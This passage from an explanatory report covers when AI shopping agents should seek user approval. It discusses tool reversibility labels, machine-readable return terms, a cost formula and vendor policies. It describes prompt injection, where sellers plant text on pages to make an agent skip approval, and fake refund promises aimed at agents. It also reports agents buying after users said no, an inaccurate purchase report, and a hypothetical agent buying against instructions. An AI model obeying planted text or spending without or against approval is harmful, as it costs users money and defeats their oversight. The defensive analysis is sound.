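
If a hint is missing, the app that runs the agent is supposed to assume the worst.

The hint about repeating a command is useful for shopping, because an agent that loses its connection just after placing an order and tries again might buy the user two coats. The destructive hint is less helpful, because placing an order adds something. A shop that follows the post's advice to mark additive tools as non-destructive could accurately give its order tool that label. An app that asks only before destructive actions would then buy without asking.

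None of the four hints can express "compensable". Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their own classes for the 481 tools they could compare with the registry, and 118 differed from the registry's class. The hints gave a more severe class for 85 tools and a less severe one for 33. Of the 13 tools in the comparison that the registry classes as compensable, 11 came out as irreversible and two as fully restorable.

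For 61 tools, the hints and the registry differ on whether the agent should ask the user first. An agent following the hints would run 20 of these tools without the approval the registry would require, and would ask for approval on the other 41 when the registry would not require it. Because the registry's own classes are unreliable, these figures measure disagreement, not the hints' error rate.

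Another Model Context Protocol post from the same month (2026) describes a possible "reversible" hint, which would distinguish moving a file to the trash from deleting it for good. This would help with files but not much with shopping, because a yes-or-no label can't express a deadline or a fee. The provider also attaches the label to the tool, while the refund depends on the item. A department store's order tool might handle both returnable lamps and final-sale earrings, so no single label would be right for both.

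Labels that change with what is in the basket would solve this. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have joined a group on the protocol's labels. According to Model Context Protocol, the group's agenda includes whether software should determine some labels when a tool is used. If it did, an order tool could label the lamps and the earrings differently.

### Testing the classes on recorded runs

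Waghmare and Sufi tested the classes on records of 2,158 runs by an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. They worked out where different rules would have made the agent stop and ask for approval. In 949 of the runs, the agent encountered instructions planted by an attacker. The attack succeeded in 47 of these runs, and in 29 of those the researchers could link it to a particular action.

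| Rule | Attack-linked actions stopped, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before any change | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility Classes, plus a record of what the agent has read | 29 | 1,904 |

The last rule stopped every attack-linked action with only nine more requests than the rule that requires asking before any change. But the classes contributed little to this result. The last rule stopped the 11 extra actions only because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible way to leak data. When the researchers treated those visits as ordinary reading, the number of actions stopped fell back to 18.

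The breakdown by type of task is more informative for shopping. Each of the two stricter rules would have asked 776 times in 456 retail runs and 332 times in 200 airline runs, so the classes didn't change the number of questions. That isn't surprising if each tool has one class whatever the customer is buying.

The runs also only loosely resemble the work of shopping agents, because the retail and airline tasks simulate customer service and none of them contained an attack. The researchers replayed old records, so nobody knows what the agent or the user would have done after a pause.

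### Why researchers label payments differently

Schemes that classify actions by reversibility can conflict on payments. *Task-State Governance* treats every completed payment as irreversible. *Revisable by Design* lists a settled financial transaction as irreversible but, in the same definition, lists a ticket booking that the user can cancel for a fee as compensable, even though paying for a ticket normally ends in a settled transaction.

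Both labels can be correct because a payment, such as one made in cryptocurrency, can be final even when the purchase can be undone. The payment's label is the wrong one for a shopping agent to check, because users mostly care about whether they can undo the purchase.

Researchers also differ on whether an action counts as reversible when undoing it requires someone else's cooperation. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, counts an action as reversible only if the agent's own system can restore the earlier state from a recent copy, without coordinating with anyone. By that standard every purchase is irreversible, since a refund requires the seller's cooperation. This is a safe assumption when the seller might refuse, but it puts a hotel booking with free cancellation in the same category as a cryptocurrency transfer.

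| Scheme | What counts as undoing an action | Likely label for a coat with free returns |
|---|---|---|
| *Can You Undo It?* | Exact restoration, or a further step at a known, limited cost | Hard to recover, if the user has to post it |
| *Revisable by Design* | Any further step that leaves an acceptable result at a bearable cost | Compensable |
| *Task-State Governance* | Steps the agent can carry out in the apps it used | Irreversible once the payment is final |
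| Metere | Restoration by the agent's own system, without outside help | Irreversible |

The last column applies each scheme's definitions to a case its source doesn't discuss. *Revisable by Design* fits shopping best because it allows for a fee and for someone else's help. But its experiments used simulated tools that were already labeled correctly, and a real agent has to work out the right label first.

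*Revisable by Design* also points out that once an agent has taken a step it can only compensate for, not undo, a cleverer model or a better plan can't avoid or reduce the cost of compensating. Changing the tools can make mistakes cheaper, for example if a shop adds a cancellation command.

Even a correct label doesn't mean that the undo will work. In *Task-State Governance*, the system succeeded in four of six trials that called for restoring an earlier state, while two simpler agents with no undo function failed all eight of theirs. An undo can also remove too much. Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring a saved copy of files removed the agent's mistake but also erased any work that someone had done since. Similarly, if an agent ordered the wrong groceries and the user then added milk to the same order, cancelling the order would also cancel the milk.

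### Can an agent tell from the web page?

Many shopping agents use ordinary websites, where buttons aren't labeled for software, so the agent has to work out from the page what a click will do.

Simple rules can partly answer this question. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent that treats links as safe but treats pressing Enter or clicking most buttons as a possibly permanent change, with exceptions for buttons with names like "back" or "search". After a click, the agent checks what kind of request the browser sent. A request that only fetches data is probably harmless, while one that submits or deletes data probably isn't. This second check is more reliable, but it comes too late for a purchase because the agent has already placed the order. Neither check can distinguish a coat, which the buyer can usually return, from a concert ticket, which they usually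 can't.

A language model can use more of the page. To measure how well this works, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, collected 4,939 actions from 193 real websites. Trained annotators spent up to an hour on each site looking for actions that changed something, and reviewers checked their labels. There were three levels:

- Safe actions have only trivial effects, such as typing a review without submitting it.
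- Low-risk actions have minor, reversible effects on the user alone, such as adding an item to a cart.
- High-risk actions have significant or irreversible effects, or may involve legal or financial risk, such as booking a test drive.

The researchers then gave models a page and a proposed action, and asked for the level. Without special training, the leading models they tested chose the right level less than 60% of the time on average and missed a large share of the high-risk actions. On websites held out from training, OpenAI's o3 recognised 47% of high-risk actions from the page's code and 51% from a screenshot. The smaller GPT-4o-mini recognised more of them, at 69% and 80%, but it got many more of the low-risk actions wrong, so an agent that relied on it would probably interrupt the user too often.

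Training helped much more than model size. Zheng and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on their data, which raised its accuracy from 37% to 80% and the share of high-risk actions it recognised from 20% to 76%. It recognised 90% of high-risk actions on new websites in fields covered by the training data, but only 67% in two fields that weren't covered, social media and entertainment. The researchers consider even 95% too low where money is involved, because the model would still miss one risky action in 20.

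These models date from 2025 or earlier, and agents have improved a great deal since. Current models would probably score higher, but the mistakes are still instructive. The older models often labelled a "Checkout" button as high-risk, although on many sites it only opens the next page. A shopping agent that made this mistake would ask its user too early, perhaps before the delivery charge appeared.

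WebGuard tests whether an agent recognizes that a click has serious consequences. Its high-risk level covers both significant and irreversible actions, so the final click would probably get the same label for a returnable coat as for a concert ticket. Even a perfect score therefore wouldn't show that a model can tell which purchases are refundable. The agent needs the seller's terms to learn what happens if a purchase is a mistake.

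### Return terms published as data

Shops have started to publish their return terms in a form that software can read without interpreting a policy page. A product feed is a file that lists a shop's goods for another company, with one record per item. OpenAI's *Product feed schema* includes optional fields for whether the shop accepts returns of the item, the number of days allowed, and a link to the written policy.

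The table shows how three records might look. The values for the shoes come from OpenAI's examples, and the mug is its sample of a minimal record. The coat is invented to show how a shop should mark a final sale.

| Field | Running shoes | Clearance coat | Blue mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| `price` | 79.99 USD | 60.00 USD | 18.00 USD |
| `accepts_returns` | true | false | not given |
| `return_deadline_in_days` | 30 | not given | not given |
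| `return_policy` | Link to the policy | Link to the final-sale terms | not given |
| What an agent can conclude | The shop takes returns for 30 days | The sale is final under the shop's terms | Nothing |

The mug is important because its returns field is empty. OpenAI specifies that an empty field means the shop hasn't said whether it accepts returns, not that it refuses them. A link to a policy doesn't count as a yes either. An agent therefore has to handle yes, no and unstated, and software built for only yes or no will misread every record like the mug's.

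Even the record for the shoes leaves out much of what decides the cost of a mistake. The 30 days might run from the order or from delivery, and OpenAI tells shops to explain which in the written policy. There's no standard field for a restocking fee, return postage, whether the shop refunds in money or store credit, or how long the buyer has to cancel before the shop ships the order. Shops also can't use the record to express a rule that depends on what the buyer does, such as a refusal to take back opened software.

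The feed also describes the shop's own policy, not the buyer's legal rights. This matters little for now, because OpenAI's standard uploads cover only the United States. But if a European shop listed an ordinary coat as non-returnable, an agent relying on the feed would wrongly treat the purchase as final, because an EU buyer could still withdraw within 14 days.

Checkout could show more information about returns, but OpenAI's specification provided little as of July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Agentic Commerce*, the shop sends ChatGPT the items, prices and delivery options, with links to its terms and policies. An agent can cancel the checkout until the purchase is complete, after which the shop's system should reject the request. The shop then reports if it cancels the order, ships it or issues a refund. The agent gets a clear answer about whether a refund is in store credit only after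 the shop issues it.

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is another standard for purchases by agents. In January 2026, its *Schema Reference* (2026) had the shop supply links to its policies at checkout. The current version adds an optional list of policies, such as return and refund terms, that apply to the items in that checkout. This is a better design than a feed because the agent gets the terms for its basket just before it pays. If the shop leaves the list empty, the agent has to follow the links instead.

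According to Kira's post *AI shopping agents can read your return policy as data*, Microsoft lets a shop set a restocking fee and add one exception policy for items such as clearance stock. (The post is AI-written marketing from a consultancy, though a person signed it off.) One exception would be enough for a small clothes shop, but not for an electronics chain with separate rules for phones, opened cameras and ink.

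Kira argues that filling in such fields forces a shop to decide what its policy is. That's partly right, and a shop should decide when its 30-day return period begins. But some conditions exist for good reasons. A shop that accepts returns of sealed headphones but not opened ones has a clear policy that can't be recorded as "yes" or "no".

### Missing and out-of-date terms

Many records will probably have gaps for some time, if only because the fields are optional and some are new. Lengow, which helps shops send out product data, lists the field for accepting returns as a recent addition to its setup for OpenAI feeds. A shop that hasn't updated its feed since then may have a generous return policy that agents can't see.

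When the terms are missing, the agent can assume that the sale is final, which is how Waghmare and Sufi's software treats unknown tools. This protects the buyer but leads to unnecessary questions about ordinary goods. Checking the shop's policy page for the item is often better. A language model can read a long policy in seconds, but knowing which rule applies is harder. For example, the policy might exclude "clearance items" from returns, while the product page doesn't show whether a coat is one.

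Return terms can also be present but wrong. According to commercetools' *Fulfillment and returns data mapping for OpenAI*, the company's software for online shops fills in the feed's return window and policy link from a single store-wide setting by default. If that setting is 30 days, the feed can list a final-sale swimsuit with a 30-day return window. Shops can change the default, but one that forgets to will mislead agents about final-sale items.

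An outdated feed can cause similar errors. OpenAI recommends that shops send their full feed at least once a day. Suppose a shop sends its feed at 6 a.m. and at noon moves a coat to its clearance section, where all sales are final. Until the next update, an agent that relies on the feed will treat the coat as returnable. Agents should use the feed to compare shops, but check the return terms again at checkout.

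### False terms aimed at agents

A dishonest seller can more directly exploit an agent that trusts refund terms by lying about them. If agents buy without asking whenever a shop accepts returns, a fake shop can claim to accept them for a full year. An honest shop would have to pay for that promise, but the fake shop never intends to refund anybody, so it loses nothing by making the most generous offer on the market. The claim also leads the agent to skip the confirmation, when the user might have noticed that the shop looked odd.

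Tool labels have the same weakness. Model Context Protocol explains that a server can label a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway. Its reference page, *Class ToolAnnotations*, says apps should never base decisions about using tools on hints from untrusted servers. The March post suggests asking whether any new label is still useful when nobody can vouch for it. A display name is still useful because the worst outcome is a bad name, but a read-only label isn't, because the app uses it to decide whether to skip a confirmation.

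An agent can safely believe almost any shop that says it refuses returns, because the worst outcome is asking the user an unnecessary question. But it needs a reason to believe a shop that promises to accept them, such as the user's past purchases there or a marketplace's own refund guarantee. Ratings in the product feed aren't a good enough reason on their own, because the merchant supplies those too.

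Platforms can punish merchants for false promises. OpenAI's *Commerce policies*, updated in September 2026, bar "misleading refund or return policies" and allow the company to remove listings or restrict a merchant. This threat should work on a shop that wants to keep selling through ChatGPT, but it's much weaker against one that plans to disappear within a month. Removing a shop also doesn't refund anyone who has already paid.

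A seller might also put text on the product page telling the agent that the purchase is fully refundable and needs no approval. Language models can't reliably tell their user's instructions from ones planted in a web page, and adding labels doesn't fix this. Model Context Protocol therefore advises developers to rely on fixed controls outside the model for safety guarantees. For a shopping agent, ordinary software could read the return fields and decide whether to ask the user, so that persuasive text on a page can't change the rule. The software would still need to check who supplied the fields.

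An agent should also save a dated copy of the terms it relied on before it pays. The copy is good evidence in a card dispute if a real shop later refuses a return that meets those terms.

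## When does the chance of a refund justify buying without asking?

An agent that has read the return terms still has to decide whether to interrupt the user before it pays. Asking can prevent a mistaken purchase, and a refund can reduce the loss from one, but neither works every time. The agent should ask if the likely savings to the user outweigh the inconvenience of the interruption.

### Act, ask or do nothing

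The basic method is much older than shopping agents. Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a Microsoft Research system that read a user's email and could open the calendar to schedule a meeting. LookOut estimated how likely the user was to want this. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked if it was in between, and went ahead if it was high.

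The two cut-off points come from comparing the expected value of each option. Asking first is usually slightly worse than acting if the user wants the action, but much better if they don't. The cut-offs shift with the harm a mistake would do, so software can act on weaker evidence when that harm is small. Refunds reduce the loss from an unwanted purchase, so a shopping agent needs less certainty before buying when they are available.

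How much cheaper depends on four quantities:

- v is the price
- k is the cost of undoing the purchase, including fees, postage and the user's time
- d is the chance that the user notices a mistake in time
- q is the chance that recourse then works.

With probability dq, the user gets the money back and loses only k. Otherwise they lose the whole price. The residual loss, which is what a mistaken purchase costs on average after the user has tried to undo it, is therefore

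R = dqk + (1 − dq)v

Now let p be the chance that the purchase is a mistake, s the share of mistakes that the user catches when asked, and a the cost of the interruption. If the agent buys without asking, the expected loss is pR. If it asks, the loss is (1 − s)pR plus a. So the agent should ask when

s × p × R > a

The formula assigns a value of zero to any mistaken purchase that nobody corrects. That is too low for a navy coat, which still keeps the user warm, and too high for the wrong shoes for a wedding.

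### Five purchases

The table assumes that an agent gets 3% of purchases wrong, that users catch 80% of mistakes when asked, and that an interruption costs $0.50. All the figures are illustrative.

| Purchase | v | k | d | q | R | Saved by asking | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones, mistake usually noticed | $60 | $8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | $15.54 | $0.37 | Buy |
| Headphones, mistake often missed | $60 | $8 | 0.3 | 0.95 | $45.18 | $1.08 | Ask |
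| Air fare, final | $420 | – | – | – | $420.00 | $10.08 | Ask |
| Air fare, free cancellation for 24 hours | $420 | $0 | 0.6 | 0.95 | $180.60 | $4.33 | Ask |
| E-book, final | $9 | – | – | – | $9.00 | $0.22 | Buy |

With these assumptions, asking is worthwhile whenever the residual loss is above about $20.83 ($0.50 divided by 0.8 × 0.03). A developer who required approval only for final purchases would get three of the five cases wrong. The agent would needlessly ask about the $9 e-book, and it would fail to ask about the cancellable $420 fare or about the headphones when the user often misses mistakes.

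The cancellable fare needs approval because there is a 43% chance that the user won't get the money back. They may not check their email that day, or the cancellation may fail. Even if the user were certain to notice, the 5% chance that the cancellation fails would leave a residual loss of $21, which is just enough to justify a prompt. Free cancellation cuts the residual loss by more than half, but the remaining loss is still large enough that the agent should ask.

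A simple price limit depends on assumptions like these, even if no one has written them down. Horvitz makes this point about thresholds that designers or users set directly. With the table's values of s and a, requiring approval for final purchases above $50 is right only if the agent makes a mistake in about one purchase in 80.

The two rows for headphones differ only in how often the user notices. The return terms and the shop's willingness to refund are the same. The agent should buy without asking only if d is above about 0.79.

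Removing the prompt can lower d. Someone who has just approved a pair of headphones expects a parcel and probably remembers what should be in it, but someone who wasn't asked may not know there is an order. Suppose d is 0.9 with a prompt and 0.3 without one. The expected loss is about $1.36 without a prompt and $0.09 with one, so asking saves $1.26. A developer who measured d while the agent was still asking would have estimated the saving at $0.37 and removed the prompt.

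An accurate message straight after the purchase would bring d back up, unlike Operator's report on the eggs, which had the wrong total.

### How often do agents buy the wrong thing?

It depends heavily on how precisely the user has described what they want, so no single value of p will do.

The evidence is worst for open-ended requests. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports on a test in which Visa had 22 agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. The buyers were also AI agents, and each volunteered only some of its needs, so the shopping agent had to ask good questions. The agents succeeded about 57% of the time, and the best two, from Google and Meta, succeeded 82% of the time. In some of the failures, the agent didn't suggest anything suitable, so the mistake cost nothing. The best agents' value of p in this test was therefore at most 18%.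 If p were 18%, a prompt would save $2.24 on the headphones and $1.30 on the e-book, and the agent should ask about both.

Real users also leave things out of their instructions. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes participants who asked an agent to buy toothpaste and didn't mention a brand until they saw the agent choosing the wrong one. It's debatable whether that is the agent's mistake, but the user ends up with toothpaste they don't like.

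Agents do much better when they know exactly what to buy. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models small budgets to buy data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. The payments were real, though often only a tenth of a cent. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each completed 79 of 80 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. Across all 12 models, 119 of 960 runs (about 12%) had at least one such error. The researchers tested the models through a gateway their company runs, and each model did each task only once. Zero errors in 80 tasks is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%, so 3% is a reasonable guess for a precise order placed by a leading model, but far too low for a vague request like "find me a good TV".

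Weaker models make more mistakes. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) tested eight open-weight agents (whose models anyone can download), which succeeded on between 30% and 67% of multi-item orders. The agent that found the most of what its users wanted also tended to buy things they hadn't asked for.

*AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes an experiment in which nine models went Christmas shopping 6,156 times and bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of runs. Claude Opus was the only model that never did. A seller who invents a deal is also less likely to pay refunds, so q is lowest for some of the purchases where p is highest. A developer who uses the average q for all purchases will underestimate the loss from fake shops.

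### Do people catch mistakes when asked?

The examples assume that users catch 80% of mistakes, which now looks optimistic.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or reject an agent's proposals in email, cloud documents and procurement. Each person judged 12 proposals, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. People who saw only a short description approved 55% of the bad proposals, so s was 0.45. The best of the four designs quoted the user's original restriction and gave the combined effect of the agent's steps in one statement. People who used it approved 24%, so s was about 0.76.

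Most of that improvement came from giving people more information. A plain log of the same facts in time order brought bad approvals down to 33%, and the difference between the log and the best design could be due to chance. The better prompts also led people to reject more good proposals, 14% compared with 8% for the short description, so shoppers might occasionally turn down a purchase they wanted.

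The median decision took 33 seconds with the best prompt and 16 with the short one. If a user's time is worth $20 an hour, the extra 17 seconds cost about nine cents. On the cancellable $420 fare, the best prompt would save $1.67 more than the short one. On the e-book it would save eight cents more, which wouldn't quite cover the extra time.

Shoppers can miss errors in prices too. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an agent planning a trip to an aquarium couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it for six participants, three of whom noticed. Tang, Chen and colleagues found in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) that people supervising an agent avoided more manipulative web designs than the agent did alone, but focused narrowly on what the agent was doing. A user might well check that the coat is black and overlook the protection plan listed below it.

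The most discouraging figures on human approval come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who approved or rejected commands from a coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one command with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

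Anthropic used these numbers to help make the case for a product that replaces most prompts with an automatic check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and had less to lose than someone spending their own money. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% means that s in the decision rule depends on how often the agent asks. At 5%, a prompt about the cancellable fare would save only $0.27, so under the rule the developer would drop it.

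It would be better to ask less often about cheap things than to stop asking altogether, so that the user is still attentive when $420 is at stake. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes this argument for agents in general. It treats the reviewer's attention as limited and concludes that a system that asks more often can be less safe. On that view, a prompt about an e-book makes the user more likely to approve mistakes later. Rules that trigger more than one question per retail task, as in Waghmare and Sufi's replayed runs, would exhaust the user's attention quickly.

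Shoppers may pay more attention than programmers when asked for approval. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. A proposed purchase is more like a plan, because the user can judge it without technical knowledge. Broderick (2026), in *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands*, reports that consumers reject about six in ten products suggested by AI shopping assistants, so they clearly do look at the suggestions. The same figure weakens the case for letting an agent buy its first choice without asking.

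A long run of approvals is weak evidence that the user no longer needs to be asked. Visa's Jack Forestell imagined an agent offering to stop asking after a thousand approvals. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. Before offering to stop asking, an agent could look at how many of the approved purchases the user later returned.

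### What does an interruption cost?

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants spent an average of 32 seconds per task on confirmations, or about 13% of the total time. At $20 an hour, that time is worth $0.18. The $0.50 in the examples therefore leaves some room for the annoyance of being asked and for the risk that the price rises or the item sells out while the agent waits for an answer.

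The burden of a question also depends on when the agent asks it. LookOut waited until the user had probably finished reading the message before it offered help. A shopping agent could hold a question about printer ink until the evening and show it on the same screen as the week's other orders, but it can't wait that long to ask about a fare that may go up by lunchtime.

Users may resent a prompt even when the rule justifies it. Many participants in the same study thought filling a shopping cart was trivial and expected few questions about it, although agents often failed at it.

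Some mistakes don't need a human check. Testers approved most of the dangerous commands, but Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of them. Its success at coding doesn't carry over directly to shopping, but software can easily compare the colour, size, quantity and total in a basket with a clear request. Chen and colleagues recommend checking receipts and listed prices before each payment, which would catch most of the traps their agents fell into. If such checks cut p from 3% to 1%, a prompt about the headphones would save only $0.36 even when users often miss mistakes, so the agent could buy them without asking. It should still ask about both fares, and about the coat, because no automatic check can tell whether the user will like it.

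### Repeated mistakes and tight budgets

An error rate of 3% could mean that every user gets about one bad purchase in 33. It could also mean that the agent gets every purchase wrong for 3% of its users, perhaps because it has misunderstood their shoe size. The average loss is the same in both cases, but p is 1 for those users.

Agents' mistakes seem to cluster. When a seller in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times. A person would probably become suspicious after making one or two such payments.

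This is a reason to ask the first time an agent buys a kind of thing, even if the amount is small, because the answer can prevent later mistakes. It also affects how to count the price of a subscription. A prompt about a single $9 charge saves $0.22, but it would save $2.59 if the charge would recur every month for a year before the user noticed.

The rule also treats one loss of $420 as equal to 42 losses of $10, though they are very different for someone with $500 to last until payday. A refund doesn't fully solve this, because the user may miss a bill while waiting for it. Developers could let users set an amount above which the agent always asks, whatever the return terms. If a developer values users' time at their wages, interruptions cost less for poorer users, so the agent should ask them more often.

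### Costs to other people

The formula includes only costs to the user, but a return also costs the seller, who may have to pay for the postage, inspect the goods and sell them at a discount. Suppose this comes to $15 for the headphones. If the agent added this to the cost of undoing the purchase, the residual loss would rise to $28.37 and a prompt would save $0.68, so the agent should ask after all.

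When hotels offer free cancellation, an agent could book five for the same weekend and cancel four of them on the last day allowed. The user would lose nothing, so a rule based on reversibility would hardly ever require the agent to ask. But the hotels would have turned other guests away. If many agents did this, hotels would probably give all guests shorter cancellation windows or charge them more for flexible rates.

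### People who simply want to be asked

Many people don't want software to spend their money without permission, however good the refund terms are. In a Visa survey reported by Chain Store Age, six in ten consumers wouldn't let AI spend any amount without approval. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust generative AI to handle transactions for them.

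The rule is only useful for deciding how an agent should use authority it already has. The formula therefore shouldn't include a fixed cost for every purchase the user didn't approve, even though a cost of more than $0.50 would make the agent always ask. A return policy doesn't make it acceptable to buy something the user has refused. *ShopSimulator* (2026) examined failed runs by Claude 4 Sonnet, an older model, and found that nearly 80% of the errors at the buying step were purchases made without confirming the details or after the simulated shopper had said no.

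Survey answers may not predict what people do once prompts become frequent. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Those users made that choice themselves, but a developer makes it for users by calculating that a $9 e-book isn't worth asking about and never offering them a setting.

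## What do shopping agents and proposed laws put behind confirmation today?

ChatGPT Wallet asks the user to approve every purchase, whether it's a $9 e-book or a $420 fare, and whether or not the seller gives refunds. Google and Anthropic have also tied approval to payment. Refund terms are optional in Google's payment protocol.

### One check for every wallet purchase

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, for adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US. It works through dots, OpenAI's always-on agents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* that each time the user reviews an order and passes a face or fingerprint scan, the wallet records what they allowed the dot to buy.

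The scan makes it hard for a thief, or an agent acting on planted instructions, to pay without the user, while the review lets the user catch mistakes such as a coat in the wrong colour. Good return terms might make the review unnecessary, but they don't replace the scan, because a fake shop won't honour its return policy. OpenAI therefore has a decent reason to keep "a security check for every purchase", even for goods the user could return.

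The wallet gives users no new right to a refund. Constantin says the card's existing protections would cover disputes such as one over a defective item. Businesses keep control of returns. A user who approves a dot's purchase of the wrong coat is in the same position as someone who bought the wrong coat themselves.

A purchase can also fail after the user approves it. OpenAI warns that sellers' risk systems may wrongly flag an agent's order as fraud and decline or cancel it. A user whose ticket is cancelled this way should get a refund, but a replacement may cost more.

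OpenAI's older rules didn't depend on refunds either. OpenAI required Operator to get explicit confirmation before making a financial transaction, sending an email or deleting a calendar event, and barred it from buying stocks. The confirmation list mixes actions that are easy to undo with ones that aren't, since most people can retype a deleted calendar entry in a minute but can't recall a sent email.

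When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, users had to agree explicitly to each step, according to Fortune (2025). The wallet puts the decision and the final total on one screen. This is probably an improvement, because people quickly stop reading repeated prompts.

### Limits that users may set in advance

In a statement quoted by Steele, OpenAI says it expects users to eventually move from confirming each purchase to delegating purchases entirely. Users would set "spending limits, purchase categories, or time periods" and approve those purchases in advance, with biometric checks and clear records of authorization.

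These three limits are only examples, and OpenAI may add others. None of them sorts purchases by whether the user can get the money back:

- A $50 spending limit would stop a dot from buying $60 headphones that the shop takes back for 30 days. It would let through a $45 concert ticket for the wrong night.
- A category limit would do better with concert tickets, because nearly all of them are final. It would do worse with clothes, where the same shop may accept returns of this season's coats but not of clearance stock.
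- A time limit gives mistakes less time to build up, but it doesn't make any of them cheaper.

A spending limit could apply to each purchase or to total spending over a period. With a limit of $50 per purchase, an agent that had the wrong shoe size for the user could buy four $50 pairs in a week. A weekly limit of $50 would stop it after the first pair.

Delegation also changes what the user checks. At the wallet's approval screen, the user can see the coat. A user who delegates instead approves a rule, such as "clothes, up to $150, until Sunday", before the agent has filled a basket, so they can't catch mistakes in it. Approval could therefore prevent a much smaller share of mistakes, even though the user passes the same face scan.

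### What dots can do outside the wallet

The wallet's promise covers purchases made through the wallet. A dot can also use websites and connected apps, where other permissions apply.

OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says users choose what a dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds that users can write Custom Rules and that a separate check takes place before a dot acts. A user could presumably write a rule such as "ask me before buying anything I can't return", but the dot would still have to find out which purchases can't be returned.

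ChatGPT's permissions for connected apps distinguish between reading and making changes. With "Always ask", ChatGPT asks before doing either, while with "Allow read actions", it asks only before making changes. Dots are similarly limited to read-only tools when they look for ways to help while the user isn't working with them, according to *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026). One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication and prepared the invoice, but sent it only after he approved.

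This rule is cautious, and it treats undoing a purchase much like making one. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television that drops in price by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request "once you approve". The user has little to lose from that request, but it is a claim made to a shop in their name, and they might not want it if they meant to return the television. However, a user who misses the approval request could also miss the refund deadline.

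Signing in to a shop is harder to classify. Since December 2, 2026, dots have been able to log in to websites with the user's saved passwords. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), once the user approves the sign-in, the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. If the shop account has a saved card, as Geoffrey Fowler's Instacart account did, the dot may not need the wallet to pay.

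Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, explains why an old permission can be dangerous. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The user may have given the agent access to the shop weeks earlier. Because that access is still valid at checkout, the shop fills the order. Only the agent's provider knows that the user said not to buy.

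The example shows why approving a sign-in shouldn't count as approving a later order. It is hypothetical and doesn't describe a fault in dots, and OpenAI's other checks might well stop such a purchase. Xcelcor also reports OpenAI's warning that its protections against hidden instructions on web pages reduce the risk but don't remove it. A careful user can limit which websites a dot may open, or delete the saved card from the shop.

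Payment checks also depend on where the user lives. OpenAI extended dots to the European Economic Area and the UK on December 2 but launched the wallet only in the US, so dots in Europe have to use other ways to pay for now. This means the strictest payment check went first to Americans, who have weaker rights than Europeans to undo an online purchase. A rule based on refunds would suggest the same order, though OpenAI presumably chose it for commercial reasons.

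### Google, Anthropic and sellers that block agents

Google's and Anthropic's browser agents started from similar rules. When Anthropic began testing Claude for Chrome in August 2025, it said that Claude would ask before high-risk actions, including purchases, publishing and sharing personal data. In December 2025, Google described a design for its own Chrome agent, which would pause before payments and messages and either ask for permission or leave the step to the user. Users can usually return a product such as headphones, but both companies grouped purchases with actions that a refund can't undo, such as sending a message or sharing a home address.

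Some sellers take the decision away from agents. Steele reports that Amazon moved almost immediately to block Muse, Meta's personal agent, from shopping on its site. In the week of the wallet's launch, United Airlines announced that it would restrict agents on its own platforms and through travel agencies and aggregators. Customers of either company have to place orders themselves or use an agent the seller allows.

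United's block on agents happens to leave a person to make a purchase that is often final. But Amazon also blocks agents, though it takes back most goods for 30 days, so neither the blocks nor the agents' own rules consistently match refund terms.

### Signed mandates and the absent user

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed Intent Mandates and Cart Mandates to record what the user has allowed. The signature lets another company check who approved a mandate and whether anyone has altered it since.

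The protocol treats purchases differently depending on whether the user is present. In the version that Google announced in September 2025, a user who is present sees the basket and signs a Cart Mandate for those items at that price, which is an ordinary confirmation with a better record. A user who will be away signs an Intent Mandate in advance, and the agent can complete a purchase that meets the mandate's conditions without asking again.

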